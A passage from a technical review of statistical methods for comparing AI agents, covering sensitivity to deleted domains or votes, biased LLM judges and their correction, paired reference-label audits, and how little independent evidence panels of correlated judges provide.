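That interval cannot show whether the correlation comes from the judges built on one particular model. Wang and colleagues therefore removed each of the five models and each of the six methods in turn, and the correlation stayed between 0.87 and 0.95. Removing a whole model takes out six variants. This is a much better test than removing one variant, because the remaining variants that use the same model or method may have the same strengths and weaknesses as the one removed.

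Another result in the same study depends heavily on which judges are included. The choice of method explained 49% of the variation in judges' accuracy, and the choice of language model explained 21%. When Wang and colleagues excluded the two weakest methods, the share explained by method fell to 11% and the share explained by language model rose to 49%. Both methods came from the same earlier benchmark, so the important deletion removes two parts together, as with DeepSeek and Qwen.

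Removing the worst methods is almost bound to reduce the differences between methods, so the reversed result isn't necessarily the right one. Wang and colleagues chose the excluded methods by their performance, so they present the exclusion only as a sensitivity analysis. A sensible conclusion is that the language model matters more among competitive methods, but a poor method can still reduce performance considerably.

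### Why the range of deleted estimates is not an interval

The range between the lowest and highest estimates obtained by removing one part at a time is usually much too narrow to serve as a confidence interval. Removing one of $n$ values moves a simple average by only about $1/n$ of that value's distance from the average, while the standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the range understates the uncertainty more as the number of parts grows.

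Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the ability of 54 models from nine agent benchmarks, allowing for differences between tasks and between scaffolds, the software that runs a model as an agent. They checked whether these estimates matched the rankings on four other benchmarks better than plain average scores did. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when they have opposite orders.

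On SWE-bench Verified, with 20 models, the ability estimates had an advantage of 0.22. Removing any one model left the advantage between 0.13 and 0.26, but the bootstrap interval was wider, from −0.05 to 0.50. On all four benchmarks, removing a single model never reversed the direction of the advantage, but every bootstrap interval included zero. Hardy and colleagues therefore call the leave-one-out ranges influence diagnostics and warn that they do not establish stability under broader changes in the set of models.

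They also refitted their main analysis nine times, leaving out one benchmark each time. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, increased the uncertainty more than any other removal. The model and benchmark deletions test different results, so they don't show that the choice of benchmarks generally matters more than the choice of models.

CORE-Bench Hard is influential because it distinguishes the models particularly well, but that influence also makes its errors more harmful. Anthropic's low first score for Claude Opus 4.5 came partly from grading faults in CORE-Bench, so this benchmark would be a sensible place to start checking labels.

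### Searching for the most damaging deletion

An analyst can list domains and models in advance. A harsher test is to search for the few data points whose removal would most change the conclusion. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

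The platform turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. Each language model $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

The scores are those that make the recorded votes most likely. Trying every small set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Give every vote a weight of 1 and calculate the scores.
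2. Take the leading model and a close rival, and estimate how much the gap between them would change if the weight of each vote fell slightly. This requires only the slope of the gap with respect to each weight.
3. Remove the votes that appear to do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen share of the data. These can include votes about other models, because all the scores are calculated together.
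4. Recalculate the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model ranked first. Any change the method finds is certain because of the recalculation in the last step. But the approximation can miss changes, so failing to find one does not prove that a ranking is stable.

Rankings from MT-Bench were noticeably harder to change, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts. Rankings based on language-model judges were not systematically more sensitive than those based on human votes, so replacing the judges with people would not necessarily make rankings less sensitive.

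For A and B, the most damaging deletions are tasks that only B passed. Removing 6 of these (3% of the list) makes the result non-significant, and removing 19 (9.5%) puts A ahead. Losing significance takes two more deletions than label flips, because a flip can turn a tie into a win for A, while a deletion can only remove a win for B.

Like the flip count, this result describes a worst case, since losing 3 of 100,000 votes at random would almost never remove exactly the votes that matter. The finding mainly means that the leaders' scores are very close, so "joint first" would describe them better than "best". It is more worrying if the influential data points have something in common, such as the same faulty reference answer. The developer of B should therefore read the 30 trajectories behind B's wins and look for a shared cause.

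### Rankings that depend on a few datasets

Searching for individual votes to remove may be too harsh a test, and removing one domain may be too mild. In *Position*, a paper on state-of-the-art claims, Oh (2026) uses a measure between the two called the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of datasets whose removal reverses the order of two models. Oh considers a comparison fragile if that share is 20% or less.

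The same paper has two other tests for fragility. A comparison fails one if the better model wins on no more than 60% of the datasets, and the other if that model's average advantage is no more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the advantage across datasets. Oh applied all three tests to ten public benchmarks in language, vision, audio and other fields, comparing up to 20 leading models on each. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one test.

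Oh examined one of these benchmarks, the 57-subject knowledge test MMLU, in more detail. Fragile comparisons were most common among the top 10 models, where developers are most likely to claim a new record. How often comparisons failed barely changed as the number of subjects rose from 7 to 57. Adding subjects reduces the standard error of the average, but it does not make one model win a larger share of the subjects.

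The thresholds are conventions, and a comparison can pass them all even when its result depends heavily on one part. B leads in all four domains, so its win rate is 100% and removing domains cannot put A ahead. Its average lead of 9 points is about 0.7 standard deviations across domains, well above the limit. B therefore passes every test, although more than three-quarters of its net wins come from domain 1.

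The breakdown test could not have failed with only four domains, because removing even one takes away 25% of them, more than the 20% threshold. These tests suit benchmarks with dozens of datasets. For A and B, the table of leave-one-out estimates is more useful.

### Narrowing a claim instead of dropping it

A result that disappears without one domain may still be real in that domain. In domain 1, B alone passed 16 tasks and A alone passed 2, with an exact p-value of 0.001. The analyst picked this domain because it had the largest lead, so it is fair to multiply the p-value by four, the number of domains. That gives about 0.005, which is still good evidence that B is better at this kind of work if the labels are right.

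The 28-point lead in domain 1 is probably an overestimate, because the analyst picked the best of four domains. Its interval, from about 13 to 43 points, does not account for that selection. A fresh set of tasks from domain 1 would give a fairer estimate.

B may also have an advantage in the other three domains. The interval for its lead across those domains combined runs from −3.7 to 9.1 points, so B could be modestly worse or usefully better there. The evidence that the domains differ is mixed. A standard test of whether the four leads are equal gives a p-value of about 0.02, but a test of whether B wins the same share of the disagreements in every domain gives about 0.19. The developer can claim that B is better in domain 1 and that the other results are inconclusive.

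Customers who know their own mix of work can use the separate results directly. If 10% of a company's requests belong to domain 1 and 30% to each of the others, B's expected lead is

$$0.1 \times 28 + 0.3 \times (4 + 2 + 2) = 5.2 \text{ points.}$$

This figure would have a wide interval, but it fits the company's needs better than an average that gives every domain the same weight.

The planning study may also support the narrower claim that plans help mainly with complex tasks. When Zhang and colleagues divided the tasks by complexity, the plans raised success by 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 points on the simpler ones. This difference is plausible, since a task with only a few steps leaves little to plan. But Zhang and colleagues describe the split as exploratory, so the claim still needs a test on new tasks.

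### Domains and models that nobody tested

Leave-one-out analysis only rearranges the data already collected, as its critics point out. If B's lead had survived every deletion, that would have shown that no one domain was responsible for it, but not that B would lead in a fifth domain. Any two of the four leave-one-out estimates for A and B also share 100 of their 150 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments.

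Four domains are also too few to establish a general pattern. If each domain were equally likely to favor either agent, one of the two would lead in all four by chance one time in eight. B's lead in all four is therefore compatible with no general advantage across domains.

The planning study's interval has a similar limit. Its bootstrap resamples tasks but keeps the same four models, so the interval applies only to those models. If we treat them as a random sample from a larger pool and calculate an interval from their four separate gains, the average gain is 7.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 19. Because the models were hand-picked, this interval gives only a rough idea of how little we can infer from them about a fifth model.

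More tasks would not fix this, as Hardy and colleagues show for rankings of models. They define reliability as the share of the variation in models' scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. As the number of tasks on one benchmark grows without limit, reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of those lasting differences, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula. The benchmarks they studied had only two or three scaffolds each, and unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web agents, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

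Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The projection assumes that the benchmarks are about equally informative, which is doubtful given the influence of CORE-Bench Hard. It also concerns ranking models in general, not choosing between two finished agents. Still, a developer who wants to say that B is better at customer service overall would probably learn more from 50 tasks in a new domain than from 50 more in domain 1.

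## Whether a fixed judge errs equally on the agents it compares

Testing B in a new domain would not help much if the judge favors B there too. Developers usually try to prevent this bias by holding the judge fixed. They grade both agents with the same model and prompt, and expect the judge's mistakes to cancel when they subtract one success rate from the other.

Evaluators disagree about whether a judge's mistakes cancel when it compares two agents. If the judge errs at the same rates for both, the measured difference between them shrinks but, on average, keeps its sign. Relying on the judge alone then hides some real improvements but rarely creates a false one. If the rates differ, the judge adds an error that can favor either agent. Statisticians call this differential error, and resampling the tasks does not reveal it.

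### How judge error enters a comparison

Let $p$ be the share of an agent's attempts that truly succeed. The judge passes some of the successes (TPR, the true-positive rate) and some of the failures (FPR, the false-positive rate), so the judged success rate is

$$q = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,p.$$

$J = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ is called the Youden index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes failures as often as successes. If the judge has the same error rates on both agents, the FPR cancels and the judged difference in success rates is $J$ times the true difference. A real improvement of 10 points then looks like 8 points with $J = 0.8$ and 3 points with $J = 0.3$.

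When the rates differ between an old agent $o$ and a new agent $n$, the judged difference has two parts:

$$q_n - q_o = J_o\,(p_n - p_o) + \delta, \qquad \delta = (\mathrm{TPR}_n-\mathrm{TPR}_o)\,p_n + (\mathrm{FPR}_n-\mathrm{FPR}_o)(1-p_n).$$

The term $J_o(p_n-p_o)$ is the true difference after shrinkage. The differential part, $\delta$, comes entirely from the change in the judge's error rates. It can be large even when the agents are equally good, so it matters most in close comparisons. The judged difference has the wrong sign only if $\delta$ has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude than $J_o$ times that difference.

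Suppose both agents truly succeed on 50% of tasks, and the judge passes 90% of each agent's successes. It also passes 10% of the old agent's failures and 20% of the new agent's. The old agent's judged rate is $0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.5 = 50\%$, and the new agent's is $0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 55\%$. The new agent appears 5 points better even though the true rates are equal. If the two agents' judged results differ on 21% of tasks, as they do for A and B, this false gain would be statistically significant in about a third of evaluations with 200 tasks and in more than 90% of evaluations with 1,000 tasks.

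The same arithmetic shows how little the judged rates of A and B reveal on their own. If the judge passes 90% of both agents' successes and 10% of A's failures, A's judged rate of 50% is correct. B's judged rate of 59% is compatible with very different true leads:

| Share of B's failures that the judge passes | B's true success rate | B's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.3% | 11.3 points |
| 20% | 55.7% | 5.7 points |
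| 28% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 35% | 43.6% | −6.4 points |

The 400 judged labels are the same in every row, so they can't show which row is right.

### Correcting with the old agent's error rates

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judged success rates:

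$$\hat p = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

A developer has to estimate the two error rates from reference labels. Estimating them once, on the old agent's attempts, and reusing them for every later version can exaggerate a false gain. In the example, the old agent's corrected score stays at 50%, but the new agent's rises to $(0.55-0.10)/0.80 = 56.25\%$, which increases the false gain from 5 points to 6.25.

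This happens because the correction divides by $J_o$ to undo the shrinkage, and this divides the differential part too, so the error in the corrected comparison is $\delta/J_o$. With a weaker judge whose $J_o$ is 0.3, a false gain of 5 points would become nearly 17. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyzed the same problem for models that share one calibration set and found that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as $J$ falls.

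The correction works when the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled data and the new data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) changed the success rate between the two datasets but kept the error rates the same, and the average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The correction's accuracy for a new agent therefore depends on whether that agent changes only the success rate or also the judge's error rates.

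Blinding doesn't keep the error rates constant, because the agents still produce different work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an earlier analysis in which three judges of web agents recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but the effect on a comparison could be large. A judge that recognizes 88% of short successes and 36% of long ones would recognize 78% of an agent's successes if a fifth of them were long, and 62% if half were.

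The same study used partly synthetic data to simulate four agents whose trajectories differed in this way. Even when the correction used the exact average error rates of the calibration data, one agent's success rate was off by 24.5 points, and the corrected ranking was wrong in all 250 runs. Estimating separate error rates for 48 combinations of length, task family and tool use helped, but the error shrank slowly as labels were added. It averaged 18.8 points with 600 labels and 7.7 points with 4,800.

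Some corrections fail because the judge flags no defects. The formula then can't return a positive defect rate, whatever error rates the analyst enters. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for customers, the judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li tested whether a judge's errors cancel out when it compares real agents before and after an upgrade. The main experiment used 35 coding agents and 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. All the agents ran on the same simple software, mini-SWE-agent, but differed in model, settings or release. Before collecting verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol then judged the patches without being told which agent wrote them. A fourth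 judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts seven-eighths of the way through, so its results appear separately.

A judge may make more errors on one agent only because that agent fails on issues that are hard to judge. To rule this out, Li used a permutation test, grouping patches for the same issue that had the same test result, such as all the failed ones, and shuffling the judge's verdicts among the agents in each group. If the judge's errors depend only on the issue and the test result, the real verdicts should vary between agents about as much as the shuffled ones. For each of the three judges, none of 9,999 shuffles produced as much variation between agents as the real verdicts did.

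To see how much this affects upgrades, the next step used three judges on 20 pairs, for 60 comparisons. After a correction for multiple testing, the differential part was distinguishable from zero in 32 of them. Simulated judges whose errors depended only on the issue and the test result met the same criterion in about 1% of comparisons.

On average, the differential part added 6.8 points in favor of the newer version. Shrinkage offset about 4 of these points, so the judged gain was 2.8 points too high. This partial cancellation makes raw judged differences look more accurate than the judges' error rates suggest. The average absolute error was 3.8 points, and the largest was 11.6.

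The tests showed that nine of the 20 upgrades were improvements and were inconclusive on the other 11. The judges' verdicts showed an improvement in eight comparisons where the tests were inconclusive, and failed to show one in three comparisons where the tests did. For one upgrade of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate measured by the tests fell by 0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 4.4. GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, and both intervals excluded zero.

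In six of these eight verdicts, the newer version also scored higher on the tests, so the verdicts are not necessarily wrong, but the judges were more confident than the test results justified. The total of 11 disagreements is not evidence of differential error, because the simulated judges disagreed with the tests even more often, in about 33% of comparisons versus 18% for the real judges. Their rate is higher because shrinkage hides many real improvements.

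Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. An error of this size is unsurprising because the correction divides by the judge's Youden index, and the judges' median indices on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38. Dividing a differential part of 6.8 points by 0.3, for example, gives about 23 points. In about a third of comparisons, the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100%.

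Part of the added error comes from ordinary noise, which the correction also magnifies. The correction multiplied the average error by 1.7 for the simulated judges, compared with 5.2 for the real ones. The increase also depends on the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 did judge, the correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

### Stronger agents, closing messages and a rule about tool calls

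The judges passed a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents. After accounting for the issue, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judge's false-positive rate was 0.76 to 0.87. The judges' false-positive rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half. Developers usually release a new version because it is more capable, which could explain why the errors tended to favor newer versions.

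Li found the same pattern in a follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, with an average correlation of 0.94. Because the follow-up used the same 250 issues, it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks. Neither experiment shows that capability itself causes the errors.

One natural explanation is that a stronger agent's failures are closer to being correct. If so, judges might also pass more failures on issues that many other agents solved. In an analysis of web agents they did, but on the coding issues the relationship was strongly reversed. The coding result removes one piece of support for the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the number of other agents that solved an issue is an imperfect measure of how close a particular patch came.

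Confident closing messages are another possible cause. To test this, Li showed each judge the same patch alone, with the agent's final message for that issue, and with the agent's final message from a different issue, using 21 agents and 100 issues. Adding the message for the same issue changed the acceptance of failed patches by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the intervals rule out average increases of more than about 1 to 3.5 points. A final message might still matter when the judge reads a whole trajectory or has no patch to check.

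Li compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tau-bench's simulated retail customer service tasks. Based on the store's database, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude's. Based on the judgments of GPT-6 Sol, it was 17.8 points higher, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. The other three judges correctly favored Claude but overstated its lead.

Under the store's policy, an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o did so much less often. The database check doesn't cover the rule, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, was prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. Across the retail tasks and a second set about airline bookings, it rejected about 90% of Claude's successful conversations and 68% of GPT-4o's. It cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successes and in none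 of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

If the judge had passed every conversation whose rejection cited the rule, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's successes, a smaller share than GPT-4o's. The rule is therefore enough to explain the difference, although some of those conversations might have failed for other reasons. The judge may have been right under the written policy. It applied a stricter definition of success than the database did, and Claude's usual behavior violated that definition.

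### How much weight these results can bear

Li recorded the plan in a private repository before collecting the main verdicts, so outsiders can't confirm which decisions came before the results. The code and individual verdicts are also private. The 60 comparisons share agents and issues, so they are not independent.

Some apparent judge errors may be errors in the tests. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of patches with access to the maintainers' fix and tests, but without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disputed the test results for 23% of the sampled failed patches that most judges had passed, and for 49% of the sampled passing patches that most judges had rejected.

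That would explain the link with capability only if the tests mislabeled stronger agents' failures more often. GPT-5.5's objections showed no such pattern, but GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the judges. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, who have not yet labeled any of them. Until they do, the results show that judges disagree with tests at different rates for different agents, a slightly weaker finding than that the judges are wrong at different rates.

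Evidence from another kind of evaluation makes it more credible that a fixed judge can err unequally across the groups it compares. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer, which sent difficult cases to a language model, marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 score was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between conditions. With 48 responses per condition, chance could explain that range (p = 0.11).

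A larger check, with 300 matched sets of responses, found a clearer distortion. In the scorer's labels, prompts that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. The increase was only 2.3 points in the labels from a second language model, used as the reference, and its interval included zero. The scorer had overstated the difference by 7.0 points (1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept the same direction under the reference. Crayton compared prompts instead of agents and had no human labels, so it supports the mechanism more than any particular size of error.

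### Reference labels for both agents

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each agent removes the bias that comes from borrowing them, but the corrected difference is still very noisy. In one of Crayton's comparisons, where the reference difference was 7.0 points, correcting each condition with its own error rates gave an estimate of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

If the judge passes 90% of successes and 15% of failures, labeling 50 successes and 50 failures from each of two agents like A and B would still leave a standard error of about 6 points in the corrected difference between them, from uncertainty in the judge's error rates alone. The developer could instead use those 200 labels to compare the agents directly on 100 tasks. That would give a standard error of about 4.5 points, if the two agents' reference labels differ on as many tasks as their labels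 from the judge do.

Li recommends a paired audit, in which the developer draws tasks at random and obtains a reference label for each agent on every task drawn. The average difference between the two agents' labels is an unbiased estimate of the true difference, whatever errors the judge makes. Choosing tasks because the judge's verdicts look suspicious could bias the estimate, unless the developer controls each task's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

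Prediction-powered inference adds the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks. Let $Z_i$ be the judged difference on task $i$, and $D_i$ the difference according to the reference labels. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \lambda\,\bar Z_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar D_{\text{audit}} - \lambda\,\bar Z_{\text{audit}}\big),$$

where the bars are averages and $\lambda$ is the weight on the judge. Suppose B's judged lead is 9 points on all 200 tasks and 10 points on 80 audited ones, where the reference labels give B a lead of 5 points. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $9 + (5 - 10) = 4$ points. The judge was too generous to B by 5 points on the audited tasks, so the method subtracts 5 from the judged lead on the full list.

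The judge's bias cancels because the audited tasks are a random sample of the same list. The verdicts still help by indicating how the audited tasks differ from the rest. B's judged lead is 10 points on the audited tasks and 9 overall, which suggests that the audited tasks are slightly more favorable to B. If the judge is not very informative, giving its verdicts full weight adds more noise than it removes, so a variant called PPI++ estimates the best weight, $\lambda$, from the audit. With $\lambda = 0.3$, B's estimated lead would be 4.7 points, close to the 5 points from the reference labels alone.

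In simulated audits of the coding agents, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference on the 250 issues about 94% of the time with 80 audited tasks and 89.5% of the time with 20. Intervals based on the judge alone contained it in 80% of comparisons. Li suggests auditing 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

Fresh labels also helped in a related problem. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) moved judges from one kind of task to another and adjusted their stated probabilities. An adjustment fitted to 16 labels from the new tasks did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for one fitted to the old tasks. However, the two adjustments used different formulas, and the study moved judges between domains, not agent versions.

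### How many labels the judge saves

A judge adds little precision to a paired audit. With 80 audited coding tasks, the interval from reference labels alone was 14.9 points wide. PPI++ narrowed it by 5%, to 14.2 points, but giving the judge full weight widened it to 19.8. For web agents, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judged result and the reference result. At best, the judge multiplies the value of the labels by

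$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The judged and true differences between coding agents had a median correlation of 0.21, so adding the judge's scores makes 80 labeled tasks worth about 84. Doubling the value of the labels would require a correlation of 0.71. The correlation is low because two versions of an agent mostly pass and fail the same tasks, so the true difference on most tasks is zero and the judge's errors make up much of the judged difference.

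Judges help more when the goal is to estimate a single rate. GLIDE's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a Python library for such estimates, used 568 agent trajectories that experts had labeled safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the expert labels. At that correlation, the formula predicts that 100 expert labels plus the verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 154 expert labels alone, and the library's best method matched the precision of 157. The judge alone put the unsafe rate at 65.5%, when the true rate was 52.5%. The larger saving is consistent with the 5%, because a judge can be quite informative about how often one agent fails but nearly useless for telling two similar agents apart.

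For A and B, the judge would hardly reduce the number of tasks that need reference labels. If B's true lead is 9 points and the reference labels differ on 21% of tasks, an audit must label about 99 of the 200 tasks for an 80% chance of establishing that B is ahead on this list. A judge with a correlation of 0.21 would reduce that to 97. Establishing that B is ahead on future tasks would take about 196 labeled tasks without the judge and 187 with it. These numbers rise quickly if the true lead is smaller than 9 points.

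### Auditing continuously

These calculations assume that the developer fixes the size of the audit in advance. Checking the interval after every few labels and stopping once it excludes zero breaks that assumption. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated 200 audits of a single success rate, checking the interval after each of up to 3,000 attempts. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

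A confidence sequence allows repeated checking. It is a series of intervals built so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value. In the same simulation, it succeeded in 99.5% of audits, but its intervals were wider. The guarantee requires a stable agent and tasks that arrive independently. The method suits a deployed agent with a steady stream of requests better than a fixed list of 200 tasks.

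The judge's outputs can also help determine which items people label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is more likely to send an item to a person when the judges' outputs and earlier labels leave its true label uncertain. Every item keeps some chance of review, and each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 10% chance counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be reviewed. This prevents the selection from biasing the estimate, and a confidence sequence lets the auditor stop at any time.

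On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, while the strongest competing method needed 1,100. This 21% saving is for estimating one average and is relative to another auditing method, so it doesn't mean that judges would save 21% of the labels when comparing two agents. An adaptive method for paired differences would still have to overcome the low correlation. Li tried a simpler version, auditing more of the tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two agents differed, and got an interval 15.0 points wide, slightly wider than without a judge.

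### When the judge alone may be enough

There is still a good case for judge-only comparisons in some settings. A developer who tries dozens of small changes a week can't send each one to experts. Judges also ranked the 35 coding agents fairly well. Their rank correlations with the tests were 0.71 to 0.79, which means they put roughly 86% to 90% of pairs in the same order as the tests. Li opposes releasing agents based on a judge's evaluation alone, but still recommends using judges to decide which comparisons to audit.

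Differential error can also be small enough to ignore. Li used 15 automatic evaluators, all but one of them language models, to make 90 comparisons of web agents. The evaluators and the expert labels led to different decisions in 29 comparisons, but in 27 of these the evaluator had missed a real difference, which is the cautious behavior that defenders of judges expect. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. It recognized 87.1% of matches and 96.8% of non-matches, and correcting for its errors did not change the main conclusions.

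Large gaps are safer than small ones, but how large a gap needs to be depends on the judge. If the judge has a Youden index of 0.84, as in the study of reviewers, reversing a true gap of 20 points would take a differential error of nearly 17 points. If the index is 0.3, 6 points would be enough. Trusting even a large judged gap is therefore risky without an estimate of the judge's error rates.

Showing that the judge treats both agents equally before relying on it is usually harder than comparing the agents. If the judge's false-positive rates are near 20%, a developer would need about 1,400 labeled failures from each agent to measure the difference between the two agents' rates to within 3 points.

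A more practical test would use many past comparisons that have both judged and reference results, with the same judge, prompt and kind of task. The developer could then find how large a judged lead must be before its direction is almost always right, and check that threshold on later versions. Those comparisons would need to include upgrades that made agents worse. None of Li's 20 pairs had an established decline, so they cannot show how often a judge would miss one.

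The threshold would also have to come from similar work. No comparison of coding agents had an error above 11.6 points, so a judged lead of 20 points between two coding agents would probably favor the right one. In retail customer service, GPT-6 Sol's error was nearly 27 points. B's lead of 9 points is smaller than both errors, so it is too small to trust without reference labels for both agents.

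## Whether several judges count as several witnesses

Because reference labels for both agents are expensive, many developers add more judges instead. If models from three developers all put B ahead, their agreement may look like three independent confirmations of B's lead.

Supporters of panels argue that each judge has its own biases. One may reward long answers, and another may favor agents built on its own developer's models. A vote among judges from different developers should cancel many of these errors. Critics reply that developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the judges make many of the same mistakes and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

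### The arithmetic on each side

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, a larger majority vote is more likely to be right. Suppose three judges each get 10% of labels wrong. Their majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028.$$

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five judges it would be 0.9%, and with nine it would be below 0.1%.

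The critics' calculation allows for a correlation $\rho$ between the errors of any two judges. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same attempts. If an analyst averages the scores of $k$ equally accurate judges, the average is as precise as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. This is the design-effect formula for repeated attempts, with judges in place of attempts. At $\rho = 0.5$, nine judges are worth $9/5 = 1.8$, and no number of judges can be worth more than 2.

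Panels with the same effective number of judges can differ in how often their majority vote is wrong. Suppose again that three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, now with a correlation of 0.5. Any two of them are both wrong on 5.5% of attempts. If the third is always wrong on those attempts too, the majority is wrong 5.5% of the time. If the judges mostly err in pairs, the majority can be wrong up to 14.5% of the time, more often than a single judge. The beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes, gives 8.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can make majority decisions less reliable even while the measured correlation falls.

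### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose two judges agree on 91% of attempts. They could each be wrong 10% of the time with an error correlation of 0.5, or each be wrong 4.7% of the time with independent errors. The second pair provides much better evidence, but the developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which pair they have. Kappa doesn't help, because it is about 0.82 for both pairs if half the attempts succeed and the judges err equally often on successes and failures.

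To measure error correlation, an auditor needs reference labels. The auditor marks each verdict as right or wrong and calculates

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two judges' error rates and $p_{12}$ is the share of attempts on which both are wrong. If each judge gets 10 of 100 labels wrong, independent judges would share about one error. If they share five, $\phi$ is $(0.05-0.01)/0.09 = 0.44$.

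Wrong reference labels can inflate this figure, because judges that grade a mislabeled attempt correctly are all counted as wrong. Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of attempts, and 4% of the reference labels are wrong. The measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.40, although the true correlation is zero.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. In two of its tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

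On 1,000 MNLI items, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02%.

Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable minority readings. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. People also share errors, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the task.

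Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 models from ten developers. They used 1,000 items from each of the same three tasks, and had another panel of 32 judges label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. They calculated three kinds of effective panel size:

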